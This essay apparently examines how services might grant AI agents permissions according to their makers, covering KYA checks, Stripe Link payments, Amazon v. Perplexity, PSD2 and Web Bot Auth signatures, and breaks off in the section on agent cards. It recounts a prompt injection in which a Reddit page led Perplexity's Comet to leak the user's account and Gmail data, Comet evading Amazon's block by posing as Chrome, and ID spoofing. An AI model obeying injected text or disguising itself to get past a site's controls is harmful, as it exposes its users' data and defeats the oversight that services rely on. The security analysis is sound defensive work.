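# Granting permissions to AI agents based on who built and deployed them

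## AI agents, the firms behind them and the permissions they ask for

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on other systems. Given a single instruction, it can search a shop, fill in a form, send an email or pay a bill, working out the steps on its own. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, by agents' direct interaction with the outside world.

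Most of what an AI agent does in the outside world requires permission from a service, which may be a bank, a shop, a payment network, a software tool provider or any other website. The service decides what the agent may do, and up to what amount, rate or length of time. In making that decision, it could consider the agent's origin, meaning who developed and deployed it and those firms' country, ownership, past conduct and legal record. Banks already do something similar with people and companies through know your customer (KYC) checks, which they use to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what risk it carries. Know your agent (KYA) is a proposed set of checks modelled on KYC, covering an AI agent, the parties behind it and its authority to act.

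AI agents began making purchases in large numbers in the autumn of 2026. Meta released Muse, a personal agent that browses, writes emails and shops, on 8 September. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by 21 October, that shopping was its most common use, and that the average purchase was over $200. Forter, a fraud-prevention company, keeps a running count of orders at the shops it serves. That count, *Agentic BFCM* (2026), puts agent orders for 26–30 November at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season.

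The multiple is that large mostly because there were so few in 2025. The trade is still small in dollars. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, cites a New York Times figure of $20 million for agent orders through the payment company Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. That is 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of every kind that Stripe handled in the same period a year earlier. At around $200 an order, $20 million is something like 100,000 purchases in four days, each of which a shop had to let through.

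### One purchase, from instruction to payment

Many of these agents pay through Link, Stripe's digital wallet. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, a manual for people who build agents, uses the purchase of a $35 book as its example. It goes roughly like this:

1. The user connects the wallet to the agent, through the same sort of consent screen that lets people log in to one site with an account from another, and asks for the book.
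2. The agent opens the shop's site, finds the book and works out how the shop takes payment. Here it is an ordinary card form.
3. The agent sends the wallet a spend request: $35, the shop's name and web address, and at least 100 characters on what it is buying and why.
4. The user reads that text on the web or a phone, and has 30 minutes to approve or refuse.
5. On approval, the wallet issues a card number that works once. The agent types it into the form and the shop charges it like any other card. If shipping pushes the total above $35, the agent has to go back for a fresh approval.

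Muse pays this way at shops that don't take Link. At the million or more shops that do, Stripe has Muse check out with the user's saved payment method. The user approves the total in both cases, and Muse never sees the underlying card details.

The wallet company and the shop each made a decision in that sequence, but with very different information. The wallet company knows which agent it has connected, and it can cap spending per purchase, per day and per thirty days. The shop may see only a browser filling in a form. Shops often turn agents away at this point without evaluating them. The reasons for failure that Stripe asks agent builders to report include captchas (puzzles meant to tell people from programs), anti-bot scripts, login walls and rate limits.

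A shop can see less about an agent that orders through its ordinary pages than about one that uses a commerce protocol, a channel through which the shop hands the agent its checkout. In the week of 7 September, most agent orders on Forter's network came through such protocols, and only 15% came through ordinary pages. By the week of 23 November, the ordinary pages' share had risen to 80%. Muse, which shops through ordinary pages, was by then placing more than half of all agent orders on the network.

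### Who stands behind an agent

Six parties have a place in the chain behind such a purchase, though one firm can fill several of the places.

By training the model, the model developer determines much of what the agent can do and what it will refuse. How much control the developer keeps afterwards depends on how it releases the model. If it runs the model on its own machines, it can watch for abuse and cut off a customer. If it releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, it cannot see what the downloaded copies are doing or take them back.

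The agent builder writes the software around the model, which controls what tools the agent can use, what it remembers and when it stops to ask a person. "Developer" can mean either this firm or the one that trained the model, and they are often different firms. A builder can put strict controls around a weak model, but it can't foresee every web page the agent will read, and text on a malicious page can make the agent act against its user.

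The deployer runs the agent and offers it to users. It holds the accounts and logs and can shut the agent down, so it is usually the party a service most wants to reach when something goes wrong. If another firm trained the model, the deployer may know very little about that training. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that deployers can form chains, where one firm runs a system for a second, which modifies it and serves it to its own users. A user can also run an agent alone, on a home or rented computer, with no separate deployer.

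The host supplies the computers. It knows who pays for them and can shut them down, but it normally has no part in what the agent does and may not know that its machines are running one. The user instructs the agent, grants it access and approves its spending, but has no practical way to inspect the model. The service controls only access to its own systems. It learns about the other five parties from what they disclose, what it can find out itself and what others vouch for.

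According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the company supplies the model, the agent software and the cloud machine on which each user's agent runs, so a service with a complaint about a Muse agent can go to one firm. Most agents are probably harder to trace. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, reports that Link was powering about 200 agents by mid-October, up from about 70 in September, and that they ranged from Muse to niche apps. Probably few of the smaller firms trained their own models.

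### The permissions, ranked by harm

An agent may ask a service for several quite different permissions. The harm each could cause if wrongly granted is roughly as follows, from least to most.

| Permission | What a wrong grant can do | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public pages | Slow the site down, copy its content | Mostly: the service blocks the agent and carries on |
| Calling a tool | Anything from a wasted weather lookup to a wiped database | Depends on the tool |
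| Paying, under a cap | Lose the user or the shop money, up to the cap | Often, through a refund |
| Logging in | Expose private data, act in the account holder's name | Not once data has leaked |
| Contacting people | Defraud or pester people who never chose to deal with the agent | Rarely |
| Joining a network | Any of the above, at every member that relies on the admission | Slowly |

The ranking is a judgement about how far the damage can spread and whether anyone can reverse it. Joining a network can do harm, though it may look harmless next to making a payment. A network here means something like a company's internal systems or a card scheme's register of approved agents. If the scheme admits an agent by mistake, everyone who trusts the register will treat that agent as approved.

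Limits on a permission can change its place in the table. A single-use card with a $35 limit is a much smaller risk than a login to somebody's email, which an agent could use to reset the passwords to other accounts, but permission to pay without a cap belongs near the bottom of the table. Tools are the hardest to place because "calling a tool" covers almost anything software can do, so a service has to rank its tools one by one.

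Others make similar distinctions. Chan and colleagues (2024) single out financial transactions and contact with real people as the settings where identifying information about an agent is most warranted. In *Know your agent*, Gordon (2026) quotes Benson Wong of JPMorgan Private Bank, who says that an agent that gets a question wrong causes "an embarrassing moment", while one that gets a workflow wrong does damage at a far larger scale. Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, asks its user before it sends an email or buys anything, and a user can let it read mail without letting it send any. A separate program, Sentinel, sits between Muse and the internet. According to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, it treats read and write access differently, letting low-risk tasks through and stopping before consequential ones.

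But those are Meta's own settings, so they protect a shop only if the shop knows it is dealing with Muse and has reason to believe Meta.

### Origin, authorisation and behaviour

A service can ask who made and runs an agent, what its user authorised it to do, and how it behaves. People in the payments business tend to combine the first two questions and omit the third. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, tells merchants to find out which agent has placed an order, for whom it is acting, and whether that person told it to. Zhuoqun Bian of Ant Digital Technologies, whom Gordon also quotes, similarly asks who the agent is, who it belongs to, and who authorised it. Both lists are good for catching fraud, but a service could get satisfactory answers to nearly all of these questions and still know nothing about the record of the company that built the agent.

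For the $35 book, the wallet's approval step handles authorisation about as well as anyone could want, because the user has seen the shop, the item and the price. It works equally well for any agent. Hermes, an agent program from Nous Research that people can run on their own Linux or Mac computers, also pays through Link. Nous Research's *Stripe Link CLI Skill* likewise requires the user to approve each purchase in the Link app and doesn't allow Hermes to approve its own. A hobbyist's agent and Muse are therefore equal on authorisation, but they differ in who would answer for a fault.

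AI agents are not legal entities, as Chan and colleagues note in their 2025 paper, so a person or company has to answer for what an agent does. They compare the problem to linking a car to its driver, which is done through licence plates and registries. They call the equivalent step for agents identity binding, which means verifying a legal person's identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. An agent ID, which identifies one particular running agent, could include the result.

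An agent's behaviour is separate from its origin. The same model in the same software can act differently for two users because one of them gave it bad instructions, an attacker hijacked it, or it malfunctioned. A developer's good record therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will handle a particular purchase properly. Behaviour is the most direct evidence a service can have, but the service can observe it only after letting the agent do something, whereas it can check the agent's origin before the first request. Granting permissions by origin means that a service allows an agent to do more or less depending on what it learns about the firms behind the agent, while also considering the user's authorisation and the agent's behaviour.

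### Four applicants

Suppose that four invented applicants ask the same payment company for leave to spend their users' money.

| Applicant | Model developer | Agent builder | Deployer | Host | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory | The laboratory | The laboratory | The laboratory | The laboratory | Members of the public |
| The three-person firm | A Chinese company | The firm | The firm | A US cloud company | Dental practices |
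| The home user | Developer of an open-weight model | A volunteer software project | Nobody else | The home user | The home user |
| The platform | Various | The platform's clients | The platform's clients | The platform | The clients' customers |

The laboratory is a large AI company applying for permissions for its own assistant. It fills every role in the chain except the user's. It has lawyers, a postal address and a safety record, and it has been involved in some lawsuits.

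A three-person firm sells an agent that reorders supplies for dentists. It downloaded an open-weight model from a Chinese company and runs it on rented machines in the United States. The Chinese company trained the model but receives none of the dentists' data and cannot switch the agent off. The agent's country of origin is not obvious. The firm is eight months old and has almost no track record.

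The home user runs an agent on a desktop computer to do the household shopping. This no longer takes unusual skill. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announces a free 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in August for local agents like this one. The only company to check is the one that trained the model, and it doesn't run the agent. The user does, and can be identified by name and bank account.

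The platform rents out tools that other businesses use to build and run agents, several thousand so far, and it offers to vouch for all of them. The payment company would see the platform's familiar name on every request, whether the agent belonged to a national airline or to somebody who signed up that morning with a stolen card. It would rely on the platform to tell them apart.

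## Whether a service should, and lawfully may, judge an agent by its maker

The payment company has four applications and no practical way to inspect the agents. It could investigate the firms behind them, or cap each agent's spending regardless of the firm. Most proposals combine the two. The main disagreement is over agents whose makers are unknown or prefer not to identify themselves.

### What a service gains by knowing the maker

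A service judges an agent by its origin mostly because it can see little else about it. It can't read the deployer's instructions to the agent, and often can't tell whether a customer sent it. Tom Loosemore, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, points out in *Know Your Agent* (August 2026), a briefing for senior managers, that ordinary bot defences can spot suspicious or unusually busy traffic but can't establish whether a legitimate customer asked the software to cancel a contract.

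Knowing who made an agent fills part of that gap, because some weaknesses are in the product no matter who uses it. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* describes an attack that the browser company Brave demonstrated on Comet, an AI browser made by the search company Perplexity. When the user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, its model treated text on the page as instructions, and Comet handed over the user's Perplexity account and email from the user's Gmail. Being careful would not have protected the user. A shop that could recognise Comet might reasonably have asked Comet users for extra confirmation until Perplexity fixed the fault.

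Of the four applicants, this argument fits the laboratory best, since one firm's choices explain most of what its agent does. It also fits the home user fairly well, because anyone can check the volunteer-built software for flaws. It is weaker for the three-person firm, since probably nobody outside the firm has ever tested its dental agent. The argument fails for the platform, whose clients built the agents.

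A known maker also gives the service someone to contact. In their 2024 paper on agent IDs, Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. One forum can block the agent, but it can still spam others. If it carries an ID that names its deployer, the forums can complain to a firm that can shut it down, though Chan and colleagues concede that the deployer may not respond.

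A service that can sue somebody may still not recover its losses. The laboratory could pay for a large loss. The three-person firm would respond but might go bankrupt, and the home user has perhaps a few thousand dollars in the bank. Contacting the platform helps only if it knows which client ran the agent.

The remaining argument is that a firm has good reason to spend money on avoiding a bad record if that record would shut it out of thousands of shops. Chan and colleagues point to web encryption, which spread without central enforcement, partly because browsers showed warnings about unencrypted sites. The precedent is encouraging, but a good record takes years to earn, while a website can get its certificate automatically.

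The threat of exclusion also works only on a firm that expects to keep operating under the same name. The laboratory does, but the three-person firm could close and reopen under another name, and the platform client with the stolen card expects to lose the account anyway. Excluding the dental agent would put little pressure on the Chinese company that trained its model, which may not know the firm exists.

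### Where origin misleads

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in the company's offices. The first attempt lost money, but the business did substantially better there with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it also gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

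The developer and the software were the same in both places, and the customers were different. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that a record earned among one group of users may not carry over to another. The laboratory's assistant can go wrong in many ways because it takes any instruction from any member of the public, whereas the dental agent reorders gloves. A payment company that looked only at the firms would probably prefer the laboratory, though the three-person firm's agent may pose the smaller risk.

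Judging agents by their origin can also be unfair to the people behind them. Chan and colleagues warn that if services attach user information to IDs because it correlates with fraud, some honest users will lose access because they share a trait with fraudsters. They compare this to toxic-language filters, which can be biased against African American English. They add that refusing people over such a trait might be unjust even if the trait did cause the harm. They are writing about users, but small developers face much the same problem. The dental firm's age and its choice of a Chinese model are easy to look up, but neither helps much in predicting whether it will overcharge a dentist.

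Limiting what an agent can do avoids these difficulties because it doesn't require knowing who made the agent. Loosemore's briefing recommends capping spending, asking the person again before anything important, giving a receipt and providing a way to undo the result. If the home user's agent pays with a single-use card limited to $35, researching the model's developer would do little to reduce the possible loss.

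Limits do little about harm that nobody can reverse, such as leaked data or a phone call that deceives a pensioner. A cap low enough for an unknown agent also restricts a good one, whose user may want to book a $3,000 holiday. So origin seems most useful for deciding which agents get more than a basic allowance, and for the few permissions where even one mistake is unacceptable. On that approach, all four applicants could start with small purchases that the user approves, and the payment company would look at the firms when they asked for more. Sanctions law may still require it to refuse a firm, however small the purchase.

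### What to do about an agent that won't say

Chan and colleagues take roughly that position. Even for payments, they suggest slowing down agents without an ID, but say such agents should still get access. Elsewhere they go further, discussing a telephone company that requires an ID before giving an agent a line, and governments that require banks to ask for one before large transactions. They stop short of a general ID requirement because people who run their own agents have no deployer to issue the ID, and would be locked out or forced to use a deployer. Under their scheme, the home user's agent could still make purchases, though slowly, but might not be able to make phone calls.

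Loosemore's briefing is less consistent. Its main diagram shows the service checking the operator's digital signature, with the instruction "No signature, no entry". But in the text, Loosemore expects many honest agents to arrive unsigned, because an agent inside the customer's own browser sends the same cookies and device signals as the customer would. Loosemore recommends proportionate limits, fresh confirmation and redress for these agents. The text is the better guide, because a service that followed the diagram literally would turn away unsigned agents that admit to being agents and let in those that don't.

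Large platforms tend to want agents to identify themselves. In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter to Perplexity, Amazon's lawyer argued that this lets Amazon monitor agents, restrict the ones that put customers' data at risk, and talk to the companies that make them. An agent that identifies itself is also easy to block. Amazon demanded both that Perplexity's agent, Comet, identify itself and that Perplexity respect whatever Amazon then decided about it.

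Browsers have misdescribed themselves for decades. A browser sends each website a line of text naming itself, and as Educated Guesswork recounts, websites used that line to withhold features from browsers they didn't recognise. So browsers added each other's names. Chrome's line still mentions Mozilla and Safari, and two smaller browsers, Vivaldi and Brave, often identify themselves as Chrome. Agents will presumably misdescribe themselves too if announcing who they are mostly gets them blocked. A scheme that depends on honest declarations has to make them worthwhile, for instance with a higher spending limit or a way past captchas.

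Payment Expert (2026) reported Perplexity's view that the agent extends the user's choice and control. Educated Guesswork similarly argues that a browser is already the user's agent, that people may block adverts or change a page's colours without asking the site, and that shopping with an AI is another way of using the web as they like. It also notes that Amazon sells prominent places in its search results, which an agent can ignore, so Amazon's interests differ somewhat from the shopper's.

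The argument for treating an agent as its user has considerable merit, but the essay also gives the best reason to doubt it. The company behind an AI browser can update it remotely, and could even send it commands unrelated to the user's request, so requests from the user's computer may not reflect the user's wishes. Treating the agent as the user makes most sense for home users, who control the whole setup, and least sense for the platform's clients, whose customers may not know what is running on their behalf.

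### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity took this disagreement to court. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer and works like any other browser, apart from its optional Assistant. When a user tells the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser window, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. All the requests to Amazon come from the user's browser.

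The dispute predates Comet. According to Amazon's letter, in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a handful of Amazon accounts it managed. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies agreed on terms. In August 2025 Amazon found the Assistant operating in customers' accounts while identifying itself as Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the Assistant, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that bypassed the block.

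That account comes from one side's lawyer. If it's accurate, it gives little support to the idea that a known maker is easier to deal with, because Amazon knew who was behind the agent and had spoken to Perplexity's chief business officer, but still sued.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, and its Californian counterpart. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the Assistant as a human customer, endangering customers' data and spoiling the shopping experience Amazon had designed. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising.

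On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until the trial. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted by Search Engine Journal. On that reading, an agent needs permission from both the customer and the site. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, she also accepted that Amazon had spent well over $5,000, the minimum loss for a claim, partly on staff time to build tools that detect and block Comet. Her order would have kept Perplexity's agents out of every password-protected part of Amazon and made Perplexity destroy the Amazon data it had collected. But the order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, put it on hold in mid-March,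 as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said much of the case "turns on the proper analogy", Stockopedia reported. He suggested that one could picture the user handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. On 4 August the three-judge panel rejected that analogy and vacated the injunction.

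The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The Ninth Circuit panel, quoted at length in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), took "whoever" to mean a person or a company, and considered the Assistant a tool, however advanced. The panel therefore had to decide whether the user or Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. The Supreme Court had held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that to access a computer is to enter it. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and returned instructions but never communicated with Amazon's, so the panel concluded that the user had entered Amazon's computers and Perplexity had not.

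Judge Chesney had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for carrying on after Facebook had blocked it and told it to stop. According to Ropes & Gray, the panel thought that case was different because Power Ventures had directly caused messages to go out on Facebook's site, and because the earlier judges had assumed access without analysing it. The panel thought the Assistant was more like a browser extension that had collected data already on users' computers and never communicated with Facebook's servers. The Assistant did more than the extension, but its maker likewise did not communicate with the site's servers.

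The CFAA is also a criminal statute, and courts are supposed to read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. If the Assistant's visits were unauthorised access, ordinary shoppers might be committing a crime by using it, and the panel didn't believe Congress intended that.

The California claim failed for the same reason. California's statute defines access more broadly but still requires a person who accesses or causes the access. The panel also weighed the harm on each side. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the panel found Amazon's security worries unconvincing and its evidence weak and abstract, including the claim that the Assistant might not pick the best price. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

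The decision relies heavily on which computer sends the request. Amazon's lawyer argued that if you cut the connection to Perplexity, the shopping stops, so the user can't be acting alone. Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's machine, and the agent would keep working without that connection. That is a good answer to Amazon, but it also shows that the request's route has little to do with who controls the agent, because Perplexity could have as much influence over the purchase in either design.

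On 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review and that the panel's ruling could dominate an area with very little case law, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest bid and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). In that ruling, the panel judged only how likely Amazon is to win, and Amazon's claims continue in the district court.

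### What the ruling left open

Amazon may still detect and block Comet by technical means, and a footnote in the panel's ruling confirms that it may regulate access through its terms of service. It has lost, for now, a legal remedy against the maker of an agent that comes back in disguise. The panel didn't order Amazon to let anyone in, although some of the coverage gives the impression that websites must now admit agents. For example, Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, writes of traffic that "no statute lets them bar".

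Contract is the most obvious substitute, and it has worked before. The company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn profiles wasn't hacking. It then lost on LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended in December 2022 with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against it, as Ropes & Gray recount. Contract is harder for a shop to use, because its terms bind its customers and it doesn't want to sue them. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users if Perplexity itself is not responsible. He also doubts it would be healthy for people to have to check every site's terms before using their own software on it.

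The panel expressly declined to rule on another possibility, tort law, which covers wrongs outside any contract. Goldman recalls that in 2007 Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, a firm whose software helped ticket brokers grab scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers operated the software themselves, but RMG passed their requests through its own internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. A maker that actively helps its users evade a block may be in a worse legal position than one that only supplies a tool.

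Cooley's lawyers think a company could still count as having accessed a site if its own servers communicated with the site, or if it kept more control over the agent. Many agents would fit that description. Muse's requests, for instance, presumably reach a shop from Meta's cloud machines. Among the four applicants, only the home user's agent works from the user's own computer, as Comet does. The volunteers who make that agent's software face the least risk under the CFAA, though they have less evidence than the other makers to give a service that wants to know who is answerable.

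ZwillGen adds that the panel never decided whether Perplexity had authorisation, because it ruled only on access. Courts could therefore return to Judge Chesney's view that an agent needs the site's permission as well as the user's in a case where a company's servers visit the site.

Regulators elsewhere have so far concentrated on the firms that make agents. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, reports that the four main UK digital regulators wrote an open letter in November telling such firms to consult them "early and openly". A month earlier, the regulators had stated that existing law applies to agents. Loosemore complains that the government hasn't said how public services will treat agents. Rules borrowed from shopping may not fit these services, because everyone is entitled to use them and people may depend on them, whereas a shop can lose a customer. The EU's AI Act likewise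 puts its duties on the makers and deployers of AI systems, and gives an agent's user no right to enter anybody's website. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does too little to spread the benefits of agents fairly.

### Bank accounts in Europe

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, gives licensed third parties the right to read a customer's online payment account or start payments from it if the customer authorises them. The bank has to cooperate and can't require a contract with the third party first. The third party must identify itself to the bank each time.

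The bank may refuse only for "objectively justified and duly evidenced reasons" to do with unauthorised or fraudulent access. It must normally tell the customer why and report the incident to the financial regulator. In November 2025 EU negotiators agreed the outlines of a replacement regulation, which keeps the right of access and lists obstacles that banks may not create.

This is roughly the deal that Amazon and Perplexity never reached. The outside firm identifies itself, and in exchange the bank loses most of its freedom to refuse. Origin still matters a lot, but a public authority judges it in advance by looking at things like the firm's managers, security and insurance. A bank could not lawfully shut out a licensed firm because it was new or had been in an unrelated lawsuit.

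However, the right belongs to the licensed firm and covers its AI agent only when the agent works through that firm's licensed service. The laboratory could afford a licence, but the three-person firm and most of the platform's clients would more likely work through a company that already has one. An agent that types the home user's password into the bank's website is not using a licensed service, so the directive gives it no right of access as a third party.

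### When the agent belongs to a rival

Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to stifle competition and promote its own AI tools (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). A service that judges agents by their makers will sometimes be judging its competitors, and outsiders can find it hard to tell whether it is acting out of caution or self-interest.

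In China, for example, TikTok's owner ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released a trial phone in December 2025 on which ByteDance's Doubao assistant could operate other companies' apps by reading the screen and simulating taps. Within days, buyers found that WeChat was logging them out, and they also had trouble using the shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay. Tencent, which owns WeChat, said it had done nothing special and that its existing security systems might have reacted. ByteDance turned off the assistant's ability to control WeChat, and soon afterwards restricted the assistant's use in banking and payment apps.

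There was a reasonable security case against Doubao, because an assistant that can see the whole screen and press any button can also empty a bank account. But Tencent and Alibaba, which owns Taobao, have their own AI assistants and compete with ByteDance for the same users. If an app would admit its owner's assistant with the same powers, the objection to Doubao probably has more to do with ByteDance than with screen reading.

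Competition law lets most services refuse every agent from a company they dislike, but it restricts firms that dominate their markets. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Bronner* (1998) that a dominant firm must normally share its facilities only if rivals can't do without them. In February 2025 the court ruled on Google's exclusion of a rival's app for finding and booking electric-car chargers from Android Auto, its system for using phone apps in cars. It held that when a dominant firm has built a platform for other companies' apps, shutting one out can be unlawful even if the app could survive without the platform. Google could defend a refusal by showing that admitting the app would endanger the platform's security or was technically impossible. US law is more lenient, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) it has rarely obliged a firm to deal with its rivals.

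Whether the European rule covers shopping agents is unsettled. A commerce protocol that a shop has opened to outside agents looks much more like Android Auto, which exists so that other companies' apps can plug into it, than like an ordinary shop page meant for human customers. If the payment company were dominant and had its own agent, it would have a stronger case for refusing the platform because it can't tell its clients apart than for refusing the laboratory because its assistant is popular. It would also need better evidence of a particular danger than the worries about price and delivery that Amazon raised in the Ninth Circuit.

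## Establishing which agent is asking and who answers for it

The payment company can use what it knows about its four applicants only if it can tell which of them sent a given request. It also needs to know which person or company will answer for the result, and which of the applicant's many agents is asking, since one may be faulty while the rest work properly.

### Identity binding, certification and agent IDs

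In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues propose three tools for this: identity binding, certification and agent IDs.

Identity binding can link a verified person or company to an agent as a whole or only to particular actions, for instance by tagging an agent's phone calls with the name of the person who controls it. One agent can be linked to several parties, such as the employee who uses it, the manager who reviews its work, the employer, or an insurer that has taken on some of the responsibility. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it only when someone needs it for a legal claim, much as internet providers share subscriber information in criminal investigations.

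Binding would also make it harder to carry out Sybil attacks, in which one person creates many false identities. Chan and colleagues mention someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts. That would have been harder if every account had to be tied to a real person.

Certification covers claims about an agent that others can vouch for. A certificate might state which tools the agent can use, how much it may do without a person's approval, or whether it deletes sensitive information after a task. The deployer or an outside auditor could sign the certificate, and the signer needs a way to revoke it when it stops being true. Chan and colleagues would limit certificates to claims that somebody can establish, which probably rules out a promise that an agent will never break a safety rule.

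An agent ID carries or links to all this information. Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest starting it with an identifier for the system, which every copy shares, followed by one for the particular instance, which is roughly one user's session. The deployer would attach the system card (a published description of the system), a database of known incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created. Linking agents this way would help if, for example, a scammer's agent started a dozen others, perhaps at different deployers, to make phone calls. Police who traced one call could follow the IDs back to the agent that started the rest, unless the scammer had picked deployers that don't issue IDs.

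A glove supplier could use an ID to identify the caller as session 4,811 of the dental firm's ordering agent. In a certificate attached to the ID, an auditor might state that the agent can order only from a fixed catalogue. The identity binding would link the session to the firm, or to the dental practice that gave the order. If that session went wrong, the supplier could block it and keep serving the firm's other customers. Each scheme now in use or in draft provides only part of this.

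### Altered, forged and borrowed IDs

According to the 2024 paper, an attacker can abuse such an ID in three ways, each of which needs a different defence.

Tampering means changing an ID on its way to the service, for instance by deleting a link to past incidents. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, lets the service detect such changes.

ID spoofing means writing an ID from scratch and attributing it to somebody respectable, such as an AI laboratory. Digital signatures defend against this. The laboratory signs its IDs with a secret key, and a trusted third party confirms that the matching public key belongs to the laboratory.

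Instance spoofing means copying one of the laboratory's genuine IDs and attaching it to another agent. The signature on the copied ID is still valid, so checking it doesn't expose the copy. The ID has to be tied to each thing the agent sends. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard that attaches a signed record of origin to a particular image or other piece of content. An agent can do something similar by signing each of its requests.

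These defences don't stop an ID's owner from lending it, though Chan and colleagues think the risk of lasting damage to the ID's reputation may deter some owners. The owner can also use the ID to buy something and give it to somebody else. Chan and colleagues compare this to buying alcohol for minors and consider it hard to track or prevent. A genuine ID can also be out of date. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card.

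### One signed request, from key to expiry

Web Bot Auth is the most developed attempt to let agents sign their requests. It comes from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Meunier and Major set out the group's September draft in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). They work at Google and at Cloudflare, which screens traffic for many websites and has its own rules on which signed agents to admit.

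Older methods of identifying an agent fall short. Any bot can give a false name, as browsers have long done. An internet address may not show who operates an agent on a cloud platform, because the platform owns the address and the operator only rents the machine. An agent could agree on a secret password with individual websites, but not with every shop it might visit.

If the dental firm's agent used Web Bot Auth to order gloves, it would go like this:

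1. The firm generates a key pair. It keeps the private key secret and signs with it, and anyone can check those signatures with the public key.
2. The firm publishes the public key in a directory, a short file at a fixed address on its own website.
3. The agent prepares its request to the supplier and signs parts of it. At a minimum these are the supplier's domain name, the address of the firm's site, the times at which the signature was created and will expire, and a fingerprint of the key. The signature and the site's address travel with the request.
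4. The supplier fetches the directory, unless it already has a recent copy, and finds the key with the matching fingerprint.
5. The supplier checks the signature against the request and makes sure it hasn't expired. It can then admit, slow down, log or block the agent under the firm's web address.

If the supplier can't reach the directory, it should treat the request as unverified rather than invalid, because the firm's website may be down.

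Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, which is a long time for a purchase. Until it expires, a signature that covers only the supplier's domain name works for any page and any action on the supplier's site, so someone who obtained a copy could attach it to a different order. The agent can prevent this by also signing the type of action, the page address and a digest of the order's contents, but all of these are optional in the draft. A supplier that relies on a signature to take payment should probably require them. Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, and a colleague were concerned that the signatures might not be secure enough for this use. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copy would fail on any other connection. The September draft doesn't include this.

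There is also no way to revoke a key. If a thief steals the dental firm's private key, the firm can delete the public key from its directory, but a supplier with a saved copy will keep accepting the thief's signatures until that copy expires. The draft's sample directory lets suppliers keep a copy for a day.

Web Bot Auth identifies a web address where somebody publishes keys, not a particular running agent, so it provides much less than the agent ID that Chan and colleagues have in mind. The glove supplier could recognise the dental firm from one day to the next, but it couldn't tell a malfunctioning session at one practice from a normal one at another. The firm could fix this by adding a signed session number to each request, which the draft permits.

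### What an agent's card contains

A web address alone conveys little about an agent. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that each agent's operator also publish a Signature Agent Card, a small file that describes the agent. The latest draft, dated 27 October, is the three engineers' own proposal, and the IETF working group hasn't adopted it.

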